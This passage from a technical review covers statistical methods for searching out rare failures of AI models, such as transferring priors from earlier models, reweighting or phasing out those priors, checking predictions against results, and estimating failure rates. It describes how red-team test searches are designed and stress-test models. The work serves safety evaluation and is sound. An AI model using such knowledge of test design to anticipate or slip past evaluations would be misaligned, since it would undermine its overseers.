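Whether clustering is worth using in the other 61 cases is less clear, because the paper does not give the error with all source models on those cases alone. The errors sum to 2.16 over all 78 cases with all source models, and to 1.67 over the 61 cases with clustering. The difference, spread over the 17 refused cases, is 0.029 per case. If using all source models gave a higher mean error than that in the refused cases, it was more accurate than clustering in the other 61. A mean error that high is plausible, since the refused targets are the ones that least resemble other models.

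The version with a correlation threshold supports this. It uses all the source models but abstains unless at least one has a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with the target. By the same arithmetic, its mean error would have been 0.037 in the 42 cases where it abstained, compared with 0.017 in the 36 it answered. A threshold of 0.5 separates the cases almost as well, with a mean error of about 0.036 in the 26 excluded cases and 0.024 in the other 52. But with a threshold of 0.3, the ten excluded cases had a mean error of about 0.025, slightly lower than the rest. Rank correlation therefore appears to be a useful warning only if the threshold is high enough to exclude a third or more of the targets.

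Either rule excludes the models least like their predecessors, whose failures are also the hardest for an evaluator to guess, so the method is unavailable where it would be most valuable. Reporting only the average error on the cases that were not excluded would mislead readers about how well the method handles new kinds of system. When a rule excludes a target, the failure search goes back to a flat prior and starts slowly, so an evaluator should set aside more tests for that target.

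A target can also pass the abstention rule and still be a poor match. The reference benchmarks measure reasoning errors and disagreements with human raters, and two models with similar errors on these may respond very differently to a jailbreak. Results on earlier red-teaming tasks would be a better reference, if they exist. In its main experiments, ProEval reports estimates for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on every benchmark these models could take, including those with the very large errors described earlier. Either these experiments did not use the rule or it did not flag these targets.

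Selecting similar models also discards recorded failures, so the evaluator has more need of the minimum variance described in the previous section.

### Judging relevance from a description

A new model has no results to cluster, but its developer usually publishes a description of it. Chen, Zhou and Al Kontar (2026), in *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation*, use a text description of the target to judge which sources are relevant before any target data exist. They show a language model the description and the data from a small group of sources, and ask it to pick the most relevant source or none. They repeat this with many groups and fit a choice model to the answers, which gives each source k a prior probability πₖ of being relevant. They use multiple-choice questions because language models are more reliable at picking between options than at stating probabilities.

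Data then correct the language model's judgement. The odds that source k is relevant become

πₖ / (1 − πₖ) × (probability of source k's data if it is relevant) / (probability if it is not)

If the language model assigns a probability of 0.8 that a source is relevant, the prior odds are 4 to 1. If the source's data are ten times less probable under the current estimate of the target than under a general background model, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, and the source's weight falls to 0.29. Chen and colleagues advise erring towards a high background probability, because one that is too low lets irrelevant sources in.

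The method's estimates provably converge to the right answer as target data accumulate, even if the language model's judgement was wrong. The published tests used simulated normal data, NASA's data on jet-engine wear and a simulated hopping robot, but not AI evaluation. In a search for rare failures, the correction could take a long time. The current estimate of the target comes partly from the sources that the language model favoured, so with few tests it can appear to support a wrong judgement. If the target passes every test, the results give little evidence about which sources share its rare failures.

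A description of an AI system might cover its developer, base model, size and safety training. These are sensible guides to which models behave alike, but nobody appears to have measured how well they predict shared failures.

### Reweighting sources during the search

Once results on the target arrive, the evaluator can use them to weight the sources, for example with the ranking-based ensemble described earlier. In *Scalable Meta-Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, Feurer, Letham and Bakshy (2018) count the pairs of target results that each source GP puts in the wrong order. They also fit a GP to the target's own results and score it on held-out results, so that the comparison with the source GPs is fair. If a source GP ties with this target GP, the target GP gets the weight.

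A large collection of poor sources can still dominate such an ensemble. A GP that ranks five test results at random has a 1 in 120 chance of getting the order right. With 200 such GPs, the chance that at least one does so is 81%. Feurer and colleagues therefore drop any source GP whose median number of ranking errors exceeds the 95th percentile of the target GP's errors.

With pass/fail scores, the weights carry no information about the sources until the target fails a test. After the first failure, they depend only on how many of the passing inputs each source GP ranked above the failing one. A source that resembles the target only on that failing input could then get most of the weight.

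*Multi-Task Surrogate-Assisted Search with Bayesian Competitive Knowledge Transfer for Expensive Optimization* (2025) starts with a prior belief about how useful each source is and updates it after every transfer. The evidence is again a rank correlation, so tied scores remain a problem, but a single result has less influence.

Some ensembles set the weights by regression, which can make them negative, so that a failure in the source lowers the estimate for the target. *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* recommends allowing only positive weights, since evaluators choose sources they believe to be similar. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested a related restriction with a single source whose results were opposite to the target's. The version that allowed only positive correlations was the most robust.

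The same paper identifies a less obvious cause of harm in how many transfer methods put sources on one scale. They divide each source's scores by their standard deviation. The error in that standard deviation depends on the number of source results, so more tests on the target do not reduce it. When failures are rare, the error is large. If a source run has one failure in 1,000 results, that failure has a standardised score of 32. With two failures, each would have a score of 22, and with none the calculation would divide by zero. Pass/fail scores already share a scale, so an evaluator can skip the division.

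### Letting the prior's influence fade

Reweighting does not help if every source is misleading. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On Provably Robust Meta-Bayesian Optimization*, therefore reduce the influence of all source runs as the search goes on. They fit one GP to each source run and another to the target's results, and choose the input that maximises

νₜ Σᵢ wᵢ [μᵢ(x) + τσᵢ(x)] + (1 − νₜ) [μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x)]

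Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of source GP i, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and τ sets the exploration bonus for the sources. The first test uses only the source runs, because ν₁ = 1. In the experiments, νₜ then falls by at least 30% with each test, and faster when the sources appear very different from the target.

Their main theorem holds for any set of source runs, however misleading. With high probability,

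cumulative regret ≤ 2(α + τ) Σₜ νₜ + β_T √(C T ρ_T)

where C depends only on the noise, ρ_T is the information gain and

α = Σᵢ wᵢ (Mᵢ/s²) (2√(2s² log(8Mᵢ/δ)) + dᵢ)

The gap dᵢ is the largest difference between source i and the target at the Mᵢ inputs in that source run. The proof compares the source GPs with hypothetical GPs fitted to the target's scores at the same inputs. GP variances don't depend on the scores, so the two sets differ only in their means, and α limits that difference. If νₜ falls by 30% each time, its sum can't exceed 3.3. The source runs then add at most a fixed amount to the regret, so the average loss per test from using them tends to zero.

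The fixed amount is very large. With 50 results per source, s² = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, α is about 4,100 even if the sources match the target exactly. The first term is then about 27,000, while the regret of a 100-test search with scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 100. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not reflect any benefit from similar sources. It is smallest when every νₜ is zero, which means not using the source runs at all. The theorem shows that the search eventually recovers, but not that it recovers within a realistic budget.

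In one simulation, two of the four sources were close to the target and two were very different, and the method quickly lowered the weights of the different ones. When all four were very different, it did about as well as a search without source runs. On real tuning tasks, it was the only method that consistently beat a search without source runs. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, there were three similar sources and seven random ones. Many settings gave equal scores, and the two ranking-based methods failed to identify the similar sources. The method's advantage was usually greatest early in the search.

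By the tenth test, the weight νₜ on the source runs is at most 4%, so they have almost no influence. If failures are rare and the first takes 50 tests to find, the search will have discarded its prior long before there is any evidence about whether the prior was right. An evaluator could slow the decay to 1% per test, which would leave a weight of up to 37% at test 100, but the search would then recover more slowly from a bad prior.

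The method's estimate of the gap dᵢ also penalizes sources with recorded failures. It compares each source score with the target GP's confidence bounds at the same input, even where the target has no results. In their experiments, Dai and colleagues average these differences over the source's inputs and set wᵢ in proportion to exp(−the sum of the estimated gaps so far). Suppose two source models answered the same questions, one with a 5% failure rate and the other with no failures. As long as the target passes every test, the target GP predicts a score of zero everywhere, and the estimated gap is 0.05 larger for the source with failures. After 50 tests, that source has a twelfth of the other's weight, even if the target has not yet answered any of the questions that the source failed. The search therefore moves towards the source that contains no information about where failures are. Calculating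 the gap only at inputs that the target has answered would avoid this.

### Comparing predictions with results

A more direct approach is to drop a prior when its predictions are clearly wrong. Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters*, start with several candidate GPs, which could come from related tasks, and eliminate those that the results contradict. They look for the design whose worst outcomes are mildest on average. In one example, the function has a narrow ridge of bad outcomes, and a GP whose kernel assumes too smooth a function misses the ridge and recommends one of the worst designs.

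For each candidate, they add up the residuals, the differences between the observed scores and its predictions, over the n tests that used it. They eliminate the candidate if the absolute value of the sum exceeds

√(ξₜ n) + Σ β σ

where the sum is over the same tests, σ is the candidate's standard deviation before each one, and ξₜ = 2s² log(2Cπ²t²/3δ) for C candidates. The first term allows for noise and the second for the candidate's own uncertainty. If one candidate is correct, it survives with high probability, and the regret bound is larger than with a known correct GP by a factor of about C. An evaluator could use a transferred prior and a flat one as the two candidates, but the guarantee requires at least one of them to be correct.

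The threshold is very conservative. Suppose a transferred prior gives 20 unrelated inputs each a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, with s² = 0.01, β = 2, δ = 0.1 and two candidates. The threshold is then 2.1 + 12.0 = 14.1. The prior predicts two failures, and the evaluator would drop it only after 17 failures in 20 tests. The guarantee uses a larger β, which would raise the threshold further.

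For a small budget, a simple significance test is more useful. If the failures are independent and the prior is right, 20 random tests produce five or more failures 4.3% of the time, so five failures is a reasonable threshold for a single check after test 20. If the target's true failure rate is 30%, this check detects the problem 76% of the time. Repeating it after every test would raise the false-alarm rate, whereas Margraf and colleagues' threshold remains valid however often the evaluator checks.

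In practice, failures aren't independent under the prior, because some models fail more often overall than others. The variance of the number of failures is the sum of the entries in K, the covariance matrix of the tested inputs. If each score has a variance of 0.09 and each pair a covariance of 0.009, the standard deviation of the total is 2.3, compared with 1.3 for independent scores. It then takes seven failures instead of five to exceed a limit of two standard deviations above the expected number, and the chance of detecting a 30% failure rate drops to 39%.

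The check is weaker at detecting that the target is safer than the prior predicts. If the predicted failure rate is 10%, 20 passes in a row have a 12% probability, so they are not strong evidence of a lower rate. For rare failures, the check has little power in either direction. If the predicted rate is 0.1%, a single failure in 20 random tests triggers an alarm at the 2% level. But if the true rate is 1%, ten times the prediction, the check misses the difference 82% of the time.

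Errors can also cancel out in a total. If the prior predicts three failures in one group of inputs and none in another, but the target fails three times in the second group and never in the first, the residuals sum to zero. The evaluator can compare eᵀK⁻¹e, where e is the vector of residuals, with a chi-squared distribution, or count failures separately among inputs with high and low predicted scores. The chi-squared comparison is approximate for pass/fail scores and unreliable when the predicted failure rates are very low.

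The targeted tests already provide part of this check. If the prior assigns a 50% chance of failure to each of its ten highest-ranked inputs, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten pass is about 0.1%. If they do all pass, the evaluator quickly learns that the predicted failures aren't there. But these tests give no information about failures among inputs with a low prior probability of failure, so the evaluator has to test some of those inputs too.

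### Reserving tests for random sampling and a second search

Suppose the evaluator has a budget of 100 tests and reserves 20 for inputs drawn at random from the pool. Suppose also that with a helpful prior, each targeted test is four times as likely to find a failure as a random one, roughly ProEval's gain on GSM8K-style questions, and that with a misleading prior, the targeted tests find nothing. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure. In the last row, the evaluator splits the budget equally between the transferred search and a search that starts from a flat prior. The flat-prior search does no better than random testing until it finds a failure.

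| Plan | 1% fail, helpful prior | 1% fail, misleading prior | 0.1% fail, helpful prior | 0.1% fail, misleading prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 targeted tests | 98.3% | 0% | 33.0% | 0% |
| 80 targeted, 20 random | 96.9% | 18.2% | 28.9% | 2.0% |
| 50 targeted, 50 untransferred | 92.1% | 39.5% | 22.2% | 4.9% |

At a 1% failure rate, the random reserve lowers the chance of finding a failure by 1.4 percentage points if the prior is helpful and raises it by 18 if the prior is misleading. It therefore improves the overall chance if the prior is misleading more than about 7% of the time. The second search lowers the chance more when the prior is helpful but protects better against a misleading one, and it beats the reserve if the prior is misleading more than about 18% of the time. ProEval's score features did worse than random sampling in 16% of comparisons. Those comparisons concern estimated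 failure rates, so they are only a rough guide to search, but they suggest that some protection is worthwhile.

At a 0.1% failure rate, neither safeguard helps on balance unless the prior is misleading more than two thirds of the time. At a 1% rate, 80 well-targeted tests would almost certainly find a failure, so the evaluator can use the other 20 for random testing. At 0.1%, even 100 targeted tests are too few to find a failure reliably, and 20 random tests are very unlikely to find what the targeted ones missed. Random testing protects against a prior that overlooks fairly common failures, but for the rarest failures, improving the prior or the severity measure would help more.

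The reserved tests are most useful at the start, because they can serve as the prediction check while 80 tests remain. Their results also update the GP, so they aren't wasted if the prior is good. If all 20 pass, the upper 95% limit on the target's failure rate is 14%. This is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't depend on the source runs.

Once either search finds a failure, the evaluator can add it to both GPs. The untransferred search can then follow up on it even in a region that the source runs ruled out, because its prior is flat. Alternating between the two searches also limits the delay from harmful transfer. If they do not share results, finding the first failure takes at most about twice as many tests as the better search would need alone.

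### From failures found to a failure rate

The share of targeted tests that fail is a biased estimate of the target's failure rate. On the GSM8K pool, ProEval's search with raw prompt features found failures in 30% of its tests, while random sampling found them in 7%. Treating 30% as the failure rate would overstate it more than fourfold. A misleading prior can cause the opposite error, making a target with many failures seem safe.

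The evaluator can correct for this if they know how likely each input was to be tested. Suppose a prior flags 100 inputs in a pool of 1,000. The evaluator runs 80 random tests among the flagged inputs and finds 24 failures, then runs 20 random tests among the other 900 and finds one. The raw share of failures is 25%. Weighting each group by its size gives

0.1 × 24/80 + 0.9 × 1/20 = 7.5%

The single failure in the larger group contributes 4.5 percentage points to the estimate, more than the other 24 failures combined. The estimate is therefore imprecise, with a standard error of over four percentage points, nearly all of it from the 20 tests in that group.

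The acquisition rules described earlier do not provide such probabilities. They always choose the input with the highest value, so every other input has no chance of being chosen, and weighting cannot correct for inputs that could never have been tested. One solution is to choose each test at random with 20% probability and by the acquisition rule otherwise, which gives every remaining input a known, positive chance of selection.

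For tests chosen this way, Huang and colleagues give the formula for LURE, the weighting used in two of their active-testing baselines. For a pool of M inputs and T tests, the weight of test t is

vₜ = 1 + (M − T)/(M − t) × (1/((M − t + 1) aₜ) − 1)

where aₜ is the probability with which the evaluator chose that input from those remaining. The estimated failure rate is the average of vₜ f(xₜ). If every choice is uniformly random, all the weights are 1. In a search of 100 tests on a pool of 1,000, a failure at the acquisition rule's first choice has a weight of 0.10. Divided by 100 tests, this adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, exactly that input's share of the pool. A failure at any other input on the first test has a weight of 4.6 and adds 4.6 points.

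One such failure can change the estimate completely, so an evaluator who reserved 20 random tests may prefer to calculate the failure rate from those alone.

None of these corrections works for prompts that a language model writes during the search, because nobody knows how often such prompts would occur in ordinary use.
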